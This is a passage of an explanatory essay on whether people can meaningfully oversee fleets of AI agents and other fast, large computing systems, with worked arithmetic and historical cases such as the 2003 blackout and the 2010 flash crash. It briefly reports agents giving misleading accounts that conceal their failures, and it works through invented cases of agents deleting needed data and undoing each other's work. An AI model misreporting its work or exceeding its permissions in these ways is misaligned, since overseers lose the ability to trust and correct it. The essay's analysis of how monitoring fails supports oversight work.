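# Can humans keep meaningful oversight of computing systems too large and fast to monitor?

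## What counts as meaningful human oversight of a computing system?

Human oversight of a computing system means that a person watches what the system does, judges it, and can change or stop it. Operators of power stations and airliners have worked this way for decades. Oversight becomes harder when a system takes more actions than anyone can review, or acts faster than anyone can respond. Trading platforms, data centres and fleets of AI agents already operate at this scale or speed. An AI agent is an AI system that carries out a task over many steps using tools such as a command line or a web browser.

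Suppose a company uses 50 such agents to maintain its software. The agents update the outside libraries the software depends on, fix reported bugs and release the changes to the live servers. One engineer is in charge of all 50. Each agent takes about 200 actions in a working day, such as opening a file, running a test or editing a line, so she is answerable for about 10,000 actions a day.

Something close to this invented case has happened. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Sumner (2026) describes using Anthropic's Claude models to translate Bun, a widely used program for running JavaScript code, from one programming language into another. He created Bun and works for Anthropic, so he is not a neutral source. He ran about 50 automated workflows over 11 days, at one stage with 64 instances of Claude. At the peak they wrote about 1,300 lines of code a minute, faster than anyone can read. Sumner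 checked some outputs by hand, but his confidence in the result rested largely on an existing test suite with a million assertions and on other instances of Claude used only to find faults in each change.

### Four steps

An overseer has to observe what the system does, understand what it means, judge whether it is acceptable, and intervene if it is not. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) describes nearly the same sequence (monitor, assess the risk, decide, intervene) as a loop, since every intervention changes the system and gives the overseer something new to monitor.

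Suppose one of the 50 agents, while tidying a database, deletes a table that the billing system still needs. Observation fails if the deletion is on line 4,000 of a transcript (the record of one agent's run, with its instructions, actions and results) that nobody opens. Perhaps the engineer sees the command but takes it for routine housekeeping because she doesn't know that billing reads from that table. Or she does know, but the agent's summary lists the table as obsolete and she trusts the summary over her own knowledge. Psychologists call this automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output even when other evidence shows it is wrong. Even if she gets all of that right, her stop command may arrive ten seconds after the deletion has run.

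Oversight fails if any one of the four steps fails, however well the others are done. If each step succeeds nine times in ten and failures are independent, all four succeed with probability 0.9⁴, or about 0.66, so about one bad deletion in three gets through. Real failures are seldom independent (a tired engineer both observes and judges worse), so the figure is only an illustration. But a company can buy a much better dashboard and get only slightly better oversight, because the other steps can still fail.

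### Oversight and control

Control is the power to determine what a system does or may do, and it can exist with nobody watching. If the company gives its agents no permission to delete tables, it has controlled that risk even while the engineer is asleep. Conversely, she might read and fully understand every transcript but have no control because she has no way to stop anything.

Manheim and Homewood (2025), in *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, distinguish control from oversight partly by timing. In their account, control is operational, comes before or while a system runs, and aims to prevent failures. Oversight either comes afterwards or belongs to policy and governance, and it serves to detect failures, repair them and create incentives against future ones. By this definition, an engineer who halts an agent mid-task is exercising control. Gaube and colleagues, like most writers on the subject,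 count live watching and the power to step in as part of oversight, which is the more natural sense when asking whether people can keep up with a machine. Under either definition, as Manheim and Homewood note, oversight can prevent a failure only where it can call on some control, and this matters more than the label. They also point to systems, such as the fuel injection in a car, that run too fast for any live human check, so engineers govern them through strict limits set in advance.

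### In the loop and on the loop

A human is in the loop when the system waits for that person's decision before it acts, and on the loop when the system acts by itself while the person watches and can intervene. In *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, Baum and Laux (2026) compare the first arrangement to a gate and the second to a switch. They observe that an influential scale of automation puts the two at adjacent levels, as if they differed only in degree. At one level the computer acts if the human approves, and at the next it gives the human a limited time to veto.

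With a gate, the engineer sees a message asking her to approve a release. With a switch, she sees a message saying that the release will go out in 60 seconds unless she objects. The two messages might look almost alike on her screen, but if she goes to lunch, the gate holds everything until she comes back, and 50 agents may sit idle, while the switch lets everything go ahead.

The gate is not necessarily the safer choice. Baum and Laux argue that a person who approves everything by habit provides no oversight, even if the process can't continue without their approval. They also hold that oversight proper is always an on-the-loop role, because someone whose approval the process needs is part of the process and too close to it. That definition seems too strict, since an engineer who examines each release and rejects the bad ones has observed, understood, judged and intervened. Baum and Laux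 do allow one person to hold both roles, but they have a practical worry that someone responsible for keeping the work moving must also be willing to delay it.

On-the-loop oversight also varies in timing. In what Baum and Laux call synchronous oversight, the engineer watches live and can stop an action before it takes effect. In asynchronous oversight, she reads the logs on Friday and can change how the agents behave the week after. In anticipatory oversight, she sets limits in advance on what the agents may do, and revises them as she learns. Baum and Laux illustrate this last mode with a car's emergency brake, which acts too quickly for any driver to correct but whose sensitivity a person can adjust beforehand. They suggest, but have not yet shown, that anticipatory oversight may remain workable for AI agents when the work is too fast and too large for the other two.

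Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026), in *Humanwashing*, object to the word "loop" for most decision systems that organisations use today. They accept it for systems that keep learning from human feedback, and for remotely operated robots, which send information to a controller and receive instructions back. A program that scores loan applications has no such return path, so describing a human as "in the loop" obscures what that person contributes. The objection is weaker for agents, which work in many steps and can be corrected between them. The warning is still fair, because "in the loop" describes a person's position without specifying what the person does there.

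### Single actions and whole systems

So far the engineer has been looking at one deletion or one release. She could instead supervise the fleet as a whole, through the rules the agents run under, statistics on what they do, and alarms that sound when a figure leaves its normal range. Gaube and colleagues separate real-time oversight, which stops or corrects single outputs, from systemic oversight, which looks for patterns across many outputs and then changes the system or the work around it. (They add a layer for compliance with regulations and contracts.)

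Sumner's project is an example of the second kind. About two minutes into the main translation run, one instance of Claude issued a command that set aside unsaved changes in the shared files, another instance restored them, and a later command wiped uncommitted work. The instances were undoing each other's edits. Before letting the run resume, Sumner had the workflow's instructions rewritten to forbid such commands in every later case, including those he would never have seen.

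Checking individual actions and checking overall patterns can each catch problems that the other misses. *Challenges of Human Oversight* (Langer, Dachselt and colleagues), a report on a 2025 research seminar, gives the example of software that matches applicants to jobs. A reviewer may find every match defensible while the pattern over months discriminates against a group. In the billing table example, one deletion among 10,000 actions doesn't change any daily average, so an engineer who watches only averages will not learn of it until customers report it.

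### The conditions for effective oversight

In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), who come from computer science, psychology, law and philosophy, start from the view that oversight is meant to reduce risk. They conclude that an overseer is effective if and only if four conditions hold.

The first is causal power, which means the overseer can make a relevant difference to the system or its effects. Sterz and colleagues exclude "pseudo-options", such as a stop button that does not work or an objection that the organisation ignores by default. Our engineer lacks causal power if her stop command halts an agent's chat window while the job it started keeps running elsewhere. In practice, she also lacks it if she has only a split second to override an action before it runs.

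The overseer also needs epistemic access, which means knowing enough about the situation, including what the system is doing, which risks are present and which action would reduce them. The engineer needs to know what depends on what in her company's software, and she needs a view of the agents' actions that does not come only from the agents. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) insist on this independence in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*. Agents can give misleading accounts of their own behaviour, including reports that conceal failures, and an overseer who reads only those accounts has nothing to check them against.

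Sterz and colleagues use "self-control" to mean the overseer's ability to decide on a course of action and carry it through, which includes being able to keep paying attention. Their example is a person overseeing a fleet of autonomous vehicles, a job so dull that a normal person's mind cannot help wandering. The same could be true of an engineer in her sixth hour of watching a quiet dashboard. On this account, her lapse is a defect in the oversight even though she has broken no rule, and redesigning the job may be the remedy.

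The last condition, fitting intentions, is that she wants to reduce the risk. Sabotage is the extreme way to fail this condition, but a conflict of roles is more common. If her bonus depends on how many changes the agents release each month, she has a reason to let doubtful ones pass. Having to file a report after every override could also give her a reason to let them pass.

Sterz and colleagues define an effective overseer as someone who is morally responsible for the outcome and has fitting intentions. They hold that moral responsibility requires causal power, knowledge and self-control, so a company cannot make the engineer responsible for the billing table just by writing her name on a chart. An experiment in *Don't blame me* (2026) is consistent with this view. Participants whose oversight role gave them no meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable, and saw a weaker causal link between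 themselves and a drone crash, than participants who had a meaningful choice. The experiment measured how participants saw their position, not how many crashes they would have prevented.

Faas, Dargasz and colleagues (2026), in *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work*, followed eight university tutors for three months while they reviewed conversations between an AI learning assistant and 159 students. Each tutor commented on at least five conversations a week. The lecturer wanted to check the quality of this feedback before it was used, and the project updated the assistant with it only once. The tutors disliked the repetition and stayed unsure whether their interventions mattered. A redesigned interface helped with some complaints but not with this uncertainty, which Faas and colleagues attribute to the missing connection between the tutors' corrections and the assistant's behaviour.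 A study of eight tutors on one course proves little in general, but it suggests that overseers with weak causal power can lose the motivation on which the other conditions depend.

The four conditions come from conceptual analysis and leave much unspecified, including how much knowledge is "sufficient". Sterz and colleagues defend this vagueness by arguing that a factory robot and a university admissions tool require different levels. They also treat effectiveness as a matter of degree, but this requires a way to measure it.

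### Counting misses and false alarms

Gaube and colleagues describe monitoring as a signal-detection task, in which the overseer searches a stream of mostly harmless events for the few that signal trouble. She can miss a sign of trouble or flag a harmless event, and the rates of these two errors are the basic measures of any reviewer, human or machine. The invented counts below cover one day of the engineer's fleet, on the generous assumption that somebody checks all 10,000 actions.

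| | Flagged | Let through | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful actions | 16 | 4 | 20 |
| Harmless actions | 499 | 9,481 | 9,980 |
| Total | 515 | 9,485 | 10,000 |

The miss rate is the share of real failures that the reviewer lets through, here 4 out of 20, or 20%. The false-alarm rate is the share of harmless actions that the reviewer flags, 499 out of 9,980, or 5%. The base rate is the share of all inspected actions that are real failures, 20 out of 10,000, or 0.2%.

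Even with a false-alarm rate of only 5%, just 16 of the 515 flags, about one in 32, point to a real failure, because harmless actions far outnumber harmful ones. At a minute per flag, sorting them would take more than eight and a half hours. If 200 of the 10,000 actions were harmful and the reviewer performed as before, about one flag in four would be genuine. An alarm's usefulness therefore depends on the base rate of harmful actions as well as on the reviewer. Accuracy doesn't show whether the alarms are useful, since a reviewer who flagged nothing would be right about 99.8% of the actions and would miss every failure.

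The cell with the 4 in it is the hardest to fill, because the engineer can count her flags but cannot count the faults she missed until they cause damage or someone plants known faults and sees how many she finds. Manheim and Homewood call the ability to detect failures the precondition of all oversight, and it is also what an organisation can most easily take for granted.

### Whether a person is present, and whether it matters

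A company can truthfully say that a person supervises its 50 agents, however many tables those agents delete. Baum and Laux trace the same gap in European law, where one provision depends on whether a human took part in a decision and another on whether the oversight was effective. Manheim and Homewood write that stating a human is in the loop does not demonstrate meaningful supervision, and that the system's developer or operator must argue that the method of supervision is adequate to the risk.

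Wilson and colleagues would ask of any such claim what effect the human has and what the evidence for it is. They cite a review by Vaccaro and colleagues of more than a hundred studies, in which humans and AI together did significantly worse on average than the better of the two alone. The losses came in decision tasks, while creative tasks showed gains. When the AI alone was better than the human alone, adding the human tended to make the result worse than the AI's own. This does not show that oversight fails, because few overseers share a task with the system as the people in these studies did, but it does mean we cannot presume that a human can only help.

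The engineer's effect is the difference between the harm that occurs with her in place and the harm that would have occurred without her. The 16 harmful actions she flagged may overstate that effect, because she may have flagged some too late to stop them, and automated tests might have blocked others anyway. If the tests would have blocked 15 of them, she prevented at most one harmful action that day. The company must weigh that benefit against whatever it lost while she delayed harmless changes, some of which may have been urgent security repairs.

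## Why might scale force people to hand monitoring to machines?

If the engineer with 50 agents gave ten seconds to each of their 10,000 daily actions, she would need almost 28 hours to read one day's work. She could hire colleagues, run fewer agents or give up reading everything. A familiar argument predicts that at large scale companies will set machines to watch the machines, because nothing else can keep up. Written out, it has four premises and a conclusion:

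1. A large computing system takes more actions than the available people can review.
2. Some of those actions do harm before a person can react.
3. Some of the system's behaviour is too hard to understand in the time available, even for a person who looks at the right moment.
4. Organisations whose systems wait for people lose to organisations whose systems do not.
5. Therefore machines take over the monitoring, or nobody does it.

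A person can't check every action if there are too many, they happen too fast, or they are too hard to evaluate. A company could address these problems by running fewer agents or making them wait, so the argument also needs competition to explain why companies won't do that.

### Slow people and fast machines

The worries about speed and comprehension are decades older than AI agents. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960), Norbert Wiener, the MIT mathematician who wrote *Cybernetics*, attacked the belief that people can always interfere with a machine because they made it. He allowed that people may in principle be able to understand any machine they build. But understanding it may take them as long as the machine takes to do its work, or far longer, and then their criticism comes too late to change anything. He compared this to a driver whose car has hit the wall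 by the time he reacts to what he sees.

His main example was programs that played checkers. They adjusted their strategy using records of past games, and after 10 to 20 hours of play and training they could beat the people who had programmed them. The programmers had chosen which features of the board to consider, such as the number of pieces, but the programs changed how much weight each feature got.

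Wiener also saw that a working stop button is not enough. A patient with locomotor ataxia may have sound muscles and still be unable to stand, because he cannot sense his body's position. An overseer who can halt a machine but lacks timely information has the same problem. In another of Wiener's examples, which does not depend on a fast machine, the owner of an automated bottle factory goes bankrupt with a huge stock of unwanted bottles because he learns six months late that he should have stopped production.

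Wiener wanted human understanding to develop at the same pace as machine performance, and he did not conclude that machines should watch machines. Where an action is too "fast and irrevocable" for anyone to step in, he wanted people to be quite sure beforehand that the purpose they put into the machine was the one they really desired. This is close to what Baum and Laux call anticipatory oversight, in which a person sets the limits before the system runs. Someone could accept everything Wiener wrote about speed and comprehension and decide that the machine should not run yet.

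### Systems that manage themselves

IBM did conclude that machines should take over, though its argument started from complexity. Stanford University's *Autonomic Computing* (2003) describes a 38-page IBM "manifesto" from October 2001, which argued that computing systems had begun to outgrow the abilities of their human administrators. Paul Horn, who ran IBM's research division, was responsible for it. The manifesto, also titled *Autonomic Computing*, attributed the problem to the industry's own success and to decades of progress under Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of components on a chip.

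According to eWeek's *Making a Computer Take Care of Itself*, Horn also said that supporting a billion internet users might take more than 200 million IT workers within ten years, or roughly one for every five users. The forecast assumes that the staffing practices of 2001 would continue. A later count of IT workers couldn't refute it, because the automation Horn was asking for would have reduced the number. This is a typical argument from volume, in which someone applies current staffing ratios to a future workload and observes that the result is absurd.

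His precedent was the telephone. The Kurzweil Library's *Using Humans as a Computer Model* (2001), a summary of a New York Times report, notes that automated switching let AT&T keep up with demand for telephones. Operators had previously connected calls by hand. The precedent is good for handing over work but weaker for handing over judgement, because a telephone exchange only has to connect the number the caller dialled, and the caller knows at once if it fails.

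By 2003, IBM's researchers were calling self-managing computers the only option remaining, because they expected systems to become too large and complex for even the most skilled people to configure and maintain. Administrators would set high-level objectives, and the systems would look after themselves. IBM called this autonomic computing, after the autonomic nervous system, which regulates the heartbeat and the size of the pupil without conscious effort. Huebscher and McCann add in a survey of the field that without this part of the nervous system, we would be constantly busy adjusting our own bodies.

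The design at the centre of the programme is a loop, which IBM Research's *Autonomic Computing Research Challenges* (2005) draws as four activities (monitor, analyse, plan and execute) arranged around a shared store of knowledge. Together they form an "autonomic manager", which sits above the component it manages. Suppose an online shop wants its pages to load within half a second. The manager works as follows:

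- Monitor: it collects measurements from the shop's ten servers, such as loading times and the number of requests waiting.
- Analyse: it compares them with the target and finds that pages have taken 0.9 seconds for the past five minutes, and that one server has stopped responding.
- Plan: it selects a remedy that the shop's policy permits, here starting a replacement server as long as the total stays below twelve.
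- Execute: it starts the server, and the next round of measurements shows whether the remedy worked.

The shared knowledge includes the half-second target, the limit of twelve, a map of which server does what, and a record of earlier fixes. A person set the target and the limit but may never learn about the fault.

These four activities correspond almost exactly to the observing, understanding, judging and intervening that make up human oversight. The substitution works well for a broken server, because a number captures what the owner cares about, but badly for the deleted billing table. Pages would load as fast as before, so the manager would find every measurement within its limits and correct nothing. Autonomic computing was also more of a hope than a result when its advocates called it necessary. In 2005, Kephart's *Research Challenges of Autonomic Computing* still described it as a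 "grand-challenge vision of the future".

### A billion decisions in a month

Horn's 200 million workers were imaginary, but a real count of agent actions now exists. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (2026) proposed that AI laboratories publish how well they oversee their own agents, and gave the company's own figures. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging* reports that Anthropic's systems analysed more than a billion agent decisions in August 2026, and that an automated monitor checked every action before the agent could carry it out.

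If people had done this instead, at ten seconds per decision, a billion decisions would have taken ten billion seconds, or about 2.8 million hours. A full-time employee works roughly 160 hours a month, so the company would have needed some 17,000 people that month to do nothing but read. That number changes in proportion to the assumed ten seconds, from about 1,700 people at one second per decision to more than 100,000 at a minute. Ten seconds is probably too short for the decisions that matter most. The engineer could read the command that deletes the billing table in that time, but she could not find out what depends on the table.

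According to the same report, about 30,000 agents work at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform. If both figures describe the same agents, each agent made one decision about every 80 seconds. A person who read each decision in ten seconds could keep up with eight agents. Anthropic's current fleet therefore makes too many decisions for people to read because of the number of agents, not the speed of each one. The company chose that number, and the volume of decisions does not show that it had to be so large.

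The 17,000 readers might also miss the worst failures. Foster (2026), in *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science*, points out that an agent can fail through a long series of decisions that each look reasonable in their immediate context. If one reader sees the step that marks a table as unused and another sees the step that deletes unused tables, both may approve. Having people read every line doesn't guarantee that anyone will connect the two steps.

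Volume alone doesn't prove that machines have to do the monitoring, because people already oversee enormous institutions without checking every decision. The head of a tax office doesn't look at each assessment, and a financial regulator doesn't approve each trade. They rely on written rules, audits of selected cases, and complaints from people who think the office or the trader has wronged them.

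The comparison with a tax office is limited because a human clerk has traditionally handled each case there, even if the head of the office never sees it. The clerk can notice that an instruction makes no sense, refuse to follow it, or tell someone, and knows that fraud can end in prison. When 50 agents replace 50 clerks, no person at any level is watching each case. Rules, audits and complaints can still work for agents, but without the support of clerks who might notice problems.

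Volume also matters less when most actions are harmless by nature. Suppose 9,500 of the fleet's 10,000 daily actions open files or run tests in an isolated copy of the software, and the other 500 change something that others use. The engineer could review those 500 in under an hour and a half, at ten seconds each. But at this volume a program has to sort the actions, and the sorting needs care because opening a file isn't always harmless, since it may contain passwords.

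### How many agents can one person supervise?

Fan-out is the number of machines that one person can supervise by turning to each of them in rotation. It depends on how long a machine can run unattended and how much attention it needs when its turn comes:

fan-out = (unattended time + attention time) / attention time

Suppose an agent can work on its own for 20 minutes and then needs two minutes of an engineer's attention. Each cycle lasts 22 minutes and takes two minutes of her time, so she can supervise eleven agents. At that ratio, 30,000 agents would need about 2,700 supervisors on duty at all times.

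If her attention time rises to five minutes because she has to recall what each agent was doing before she can judge it, her fan-out falls from 11 to 5. The formula also assumes that agents need her one at a time. If three get into trouble together, two have to wait, so 11 is an upper limit.

A higher fan-out may just mean that the supervisor looks less often. Suppose the engineer keeps all 50 agents and gives each two minutes in turn. A cycle now takes 100 minutes and each agent runs unattended for 98 of them, so her fan-out is (98 + 2) / 2 = 50, even though the agents have not improved. At 200 actions in an eight-hour day, an agent takes about 41 actions between her visits, which leaves her about three seconds to review each one.

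The formula measures oversight only if the unattended time is the longest an agent can safely run unchecked. If that is 20 minutes, the company needs five supervisors for 50 agents, regardless of how many agents it actually assigns to each supervisor. To find the safe period, the company needs evidence about how often agents fail, how quickly the damage grows and whether anyone can repair it.

Foster concludes that supervision at scale means allocating scarce attention. One person may be able to supervise one agent in detail, but not hundreds, so somebody has to decide which agents and actions to check. He writes that automated supervisors "may assist" when human attention cannot scale, which is a more cautious claim than saying machines must take over.

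### When speed defeats intervention

A person who watches a running system can prevent lasting harm only if

time to notice + time to understand + time to act < time until the harm is past repair

Wiener's two conditions, "fast" and "irrevocable", both belong on the right-hand side of the inequality. The billing table disappears in an instant, so if the engineer needs four minutes to notice, understand and respond, she cannot stop the command in time. But if the database keeps copies for 30 days, she has 30 days to reverse it. The inequality also explains the bottle factory, where nothing happened quickly but the owner took half a year to notice.

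So the speed premise holds where harm is both quick and irreversible. A backup can't undo the harm when an agent sends customer records to an outsider, pays a fraudulent invoice or publishes a password. Other harm is often only partly reversible. Restoring the billing table recovers the data, but it doesn't undo a week of wrong bills to customers, and such consequences grow the longer the engineer takes to notice.

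Designers can change which side of the inequality is larger. Foster proposes that the services agents use should declare which actions are reversible, and that agents should need stronger justification for irreversible ones. A company can also make an irreversible action wait for approval. For example, a machine that composes a payment order in a tenth of a second can hold it for an hour, which gives a person time to decide whether to approve it.

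A system can't wait for a person when the delay itself would do harm, as with a car's emergency brake or a defence against a computer attack in progress. In those cases, a person can only set the limits beforehand. For most of what a software agent does, though, waiting only slows the work. Speed then forces a company to delegate only if it cannot accept the delay, so the argument from speed depends heavily on the argument from competition.

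### Understanding in time

AI agents are harder to understand than IBM's autonomic managers were. Foster distinguishes systems that execute a policy from systems that generate one. A program that restarts failed servers follows rules that its developers wrote, and they can inspect and test those rules before anything goes wrong. An agent told to "reduce our database costs" works out a course of action while it runs, so engineers can test the agent in advance but can't inspect its plan. Foster treats the distinction as a continuum, and Wiener's checkers programs, which revised their own strategies within features their programmers had fixed, would fall somewhere in the middle.

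Groups of agents may be even harder to monitor. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, lists two relevant problems among the possible failures of such groups: oversight may be overwhelmed before people can intervene, and messages between agents may drift into forms people can't read. The list doesn't establish how common these failures are.

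A person can sometimes judge a result without understanding how the machine reached it. Wiener's programmers could tell that they had lost at checkers, and Sumner did not need to follow every line of the new code to see whether Bun's existing tests passed. Reid and colleagues describe software engineering as something of an exception, because programs can verify its outputs and errors surface quickly. Legal work needs a qualified practitioner to verify it. Long-range plans have no ground truth for checking whether they were the best choice, and early mistakes compound. The comprehension premise is therefore strongest where results are hard to check, which is also where a reliable automated monitor is hardest to build.

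If the engineer can't understand what an agent did, she can't independently check a monitor's report that it was harmless. As people understand less, they need more help from machines and are less able to judge that help. The comprehension premise therefore supports handing over the monitoring, but it also casts doubt on whether what remains would count as human oversight.

### What competition does and doesn't force

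When human review holds up work, there is pressure to stop waiting for people. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human code review became the constraint inside Anthropic as Claude wrote more of the code. The company called this an example of Amdahl's law, by which speeding up one part of a process exposes the next slowest part. If a fraction *p* of the work becomes *s* times faster, the whole becomes 1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*) times faster.

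Suppose a software change takes eight hours to write and two hours to review. An agent that writes ten times faster makes the whole process about 3.6 times faster. An agent that writes instantly makes it five times faster, which is the limit because the two hours of review remain. Review then takes all of the time instead of a fifth of it, so a manager who wants to go even faster has to speed up the reviewer or remove them.

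*Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, by thezvi, reproduces Nathan Calvin's list of criticisms of Anthropic, which includes the remark "you can't do safety from second place". The competitive premise behind this remark is that a company that holds back gives up its influence along with its lead. The list also includes Anthropic's decision to abandon its unilateral commitments to slow or stop if it could not give enough assurance about risk.

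These examples show that companies have a strong incentive to skip human review, but not that they are forced to. Waiting for review does not always put a company at a disadvantage. The engineer's employer may gain a day on its rivals by skipping review and then lose its customers when the bills stop arriving. Competition discourages carelessness when the damage is visible and falls on the company that caused it. It does so much less when the damage falls on outsiders or takes years to appear, so the premise is strongest in those cases. Rules that bind all competitors can also change the incentive, and The Next Web reports that Anthropic itself has called for a verifiable global mechanism to slow or pause development.

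How much a company loses by waiting also depends on how often its systems have to wait. If an agent paused for one minute before each of its 200 daily actions, it would lose 200 minutes, more than 40% of an eight-hour day. If it paused for half an hour before each of its two riskiest actions, it would lose one hour, and it might fill that hour with other work. A rival that never waits would have a large advantage over a company that pauses before every action, but only a small one over a company that pauses before the riskiest two.

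### What has to pass to machines

The conclusion leaves out several options between machine monitoring and no monitoring. The company can run fewer agents, remove dangerous permissions, have people check a small sample of the work, or supervise the fleet through overall statistics.

Most of these still hand something to a machine, since a program enforces the permissions and compiles the statistics. But the machines can be very different. A rule that prevents any agent from deleting a table on a live server is a few lines long, and the engineer can read it, test it and predict what it will do. An AI model that reads transcripts and flags any that look suspicious can catch failures that no one wrote a rule for, but she can't inspect its judgement in the same way. Foster favours placing the most important limits in small, trusted mechanisms outside the agent, because engineers can verify these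 far more easily than open-ended ones. The argument from scale is no reason to prefer one kind of monitor to the other, although the choice largely determines how much people can still know and correct.

If the company keeps all its agents, a program has to review their actions first, because the engineer would need 28 hours to read one day's worth. She could still make the final decision on some actions if a rule let 9,980 of the fleet's daily actions through and held the other 20 until she approved or rejected each one. She would then have time to find out what depends on the billing table before anyone deletes it. But she would see only the actions the rule held, so if an agent emptied the table row by row, using a command the rule didn't cover, the deletion would go through without her review.

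## What happened when earlier computing systems outran their operators?

Electricity grids, stock exchanges and cloud computing services automated much of their monitoring long before AI agents existed. Official accounts of four of their worst failures describe what the machines did, what the people in charge could see, and what finally stopped the damage. Some accounts are more independent than others. Government bodies investigated a blackout and a market crash, but the order against the trading firm Knight Capital came from a settlement in which the firm neither admitted nor denied the findings, and Amazon wrote the account of its own outage.

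### A control room without alarms

The blackout of 14 August 2003 hit an area of the United States and Canada with an estimated 50 million people. Parts of the United States had no power for four days, and estimates of the American cost run from $4 billion to $10 billion. It began in Ohio, where the power company FirstEnergy relied on software to sound an alarm when a line or other equipment left its normal state. Operators need such alarms because, as the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Final Report on the August 14, 2003 Blackout* (2004) explains, nobody can watch and understand everything on a power system at once. The afternoon went as follows:

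- 14:14: The alarm software stalls while processing a single event. The operators receive no more alarms, and no warning that the alarms have stopped.
- 14:32: A neighbouring company, AEP, phones to say that a high-voltage line has tripped (disconnected automatically) and come back. FirstEnergy's operator has no alarm for it and dismisses the report.
- 14:41: The server running the alarm software fails. The stalled program moves to a backup server, which fails 13 minutes later. Automatic messages alert the IT staff, who don't tell the control room.
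- 15:05: The first of three major lines touches an overgrown tree and trips.
- 15:08: The IT staff restart the main server. Their checks show every process running, but the alarms are still frozen.
- 15:32 and 15:41: The other two lines touch trees and trip.
- 15:42: A control-room operator tells the IT staff that the alarms aren't working.
- 16:06: Another major line, Sammis-Star, trips.
- 16:10 to 16:12: Lines and power stations disconnect across the region, which breaks up into electrical islands.

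FirstEnergy's control room took almost an hour and a half to report the alarm system's failure to the people who could fix it. During that time, the rest of the computer system kept collecting valid measurements and sending them to neighbouring companies. The operators could have read those measurements screen by screen, but they saw no reason to, because the failed alarm system was silent, as it would have been if the grid were healthy. FirstEnergy had not set up an alarm for the failure of the alarm system, though it could have. Some paper charts in the control room kept scrolling while their pens repeated the last reading, and the investigators found no sign that anyone noticed the flat lines.

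MISO, the regional coordinator, also failed to notice when the first major line tripped. It received a signal, but its screens showed only that some circuit breakers had changed status, and an operator had to look up which line they belonged to. MISO's staff learned that the line had tripped when they read the logs that evening.

For most of the afternoon, events on the grid moved slowly enough for people to respond. An hour passed between the loss of the first major line and the loss of Sammis-Star, and dispatchers had the authority to relieve overloaded lines by cutting off some customers. In the terms of Sterz and colleagues, they had causal power but not epistemic access. After 15:42, FirstEnergy's staff discussed a full restart of the computer system, which later proved to be the only cure. They decided against it because it would have left them with even less information while the grid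 was precarious. The final cascade took only minutes, and no operator stopped it.

The software fault involved in the 2003 blackout lay somewhere in four million lines of code, according to The Register's *Tracking the Blackout bug* (2004). NERC, the industry's reliability council, refused to call the fault a cause. Its *August 14, 2003, Blackout* (2004) counts as causes only the decisions, actions and failures to act of people and organisations, including the failure to control tree growth. The Task Force wanted compliance with reliability rules to become mandatory, with substantial penalties, and Congress legislated for this in 2005.

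### A five-second pause

No single operator was in charge of the trading that led to the crash of 6 May 2010. More than 250 firms and 9,000 user accounts were active that afternoon in the market for E-mini futures, contracts that track the S&P 500 share index. *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010) is the official account by staff of the CFTC and SEC, the US futures and securities regulators. It describes how, at 2:32 p.m., when traders were already nervous, a large investor started a program to sell 75,000 of these contracts. The program set its selling rate at 9% of the volume traded in the previous minute, regardless of price or time. When other traders' programs began rapidly trading the same contracts among themselves, volume rose, so the program sold faster as prices fell.

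Traders could see prices falling but didn't know why. For most of that hour, the usual signs of trouble were also missing. Duffy (2010), testifying to the US Senate for CME Group, which owns the exchange, described largely orderly trading, with the best buying and selling prices only a quarter of a point apart. Then, at 2:45:28, the price fell 12.75 points in about half a second, and the gap between buying and selling prices widened to 6.5 points for less than a millisecond. A program at the exchange paused trading for five seconds.

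The exchange had built the pause to interrupt chains of "stop-loss" orders, which sell automatically when the price falls to a chosen level. Each sale can push the price down far enough to trigger the next. During the pause, traders could enter, change or cancel orders, but no trades could go through. CME Group (2010) credits the pause with bringing in enough willing buyers to start the recovery. The company was crediting its own mechanism, and we can't know what would have happened without it, but the futures price did hit its low for the day just as the pause began.

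A person can cancel an order in five seconds, but can hardly work out what has gone wrong in a market. Many of the buyers who returned were probably programs too. The exchange stopped the fall in futures without anyone understanding it, as the official explanation came out almost five months later, on 30 September.

The pause covered only futures. Some individual shares kept trading at a penny because brokers had left "stub quotes" in the system, which are placeholder offers at prices they never expected anyone to accept. Afterwards, people at the exchanges decided to cancel trades priced more than 60% away from pre-crash levels. CME Group asked for an end to stub quotes and for uniform rules, set in advance, on which trades to cancel.

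### How a halt buys time

An automatic trading halt, or circuit breaker, stops a market when prices move by a set amount. The United States introduced market-wide halts after the crash of October 1987, but they did not stop trading on 6 May 2010 because, that late in the day, the rules required a 20% fall in the Dow Jones index of large companies, which was down only about 9%. Regulators then lowered the thresholds and added pauses for individual shares whose prices move too far from their recent averages. Under the present rules, a 7% fall in the S&P 500 from the previous day's close stops share trading for 15 minutes, a 13% fall stops it for another 15, and a 20% fall closes the market for the day. The index reached the 7% threshold four times in March 2020, halting trading each time.

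A trading halt gives people more time to notice, understand and act before the harm becomes irreversible. In 15 minutes, a firm can find out whether its own program is selling by mistake, a bank can arrange cash for a client, and an investor can check whether any news explains the fall. The machine only has to compare two numbers to trigger the halt, while people judge what the fall means.

This works because closing a market for a quarter of an hour does limited harm. On a power grid, automatic disconnection protects lines and generators from damage, but it harms customers by cutting off their power. A halt can also make matters worse if investors see it coming. When China's stock exchanges introduced market-wide halts in January 2016, falling prices closed trading for the day twice in the first four days. Critics argued that investors had rushed to sell before the halt could trap them,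 and the authorities suspended the scheme that week.

### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

Knight Capital handled about 10% of trading in listed US shares. Its order-routing program, SMARS, split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to the markets. According to the SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), Knight installed new code on the program's servers in late July 2012, but a technician missed one of the eight, and nobody checked. The new code reused a setting that had once activated Power Peg, a function Knight had stopped using in 2003 but had not deleted. In 2005, Knight had moved the counter Power Peg used to detect when an order was complete, and had not retested the function.

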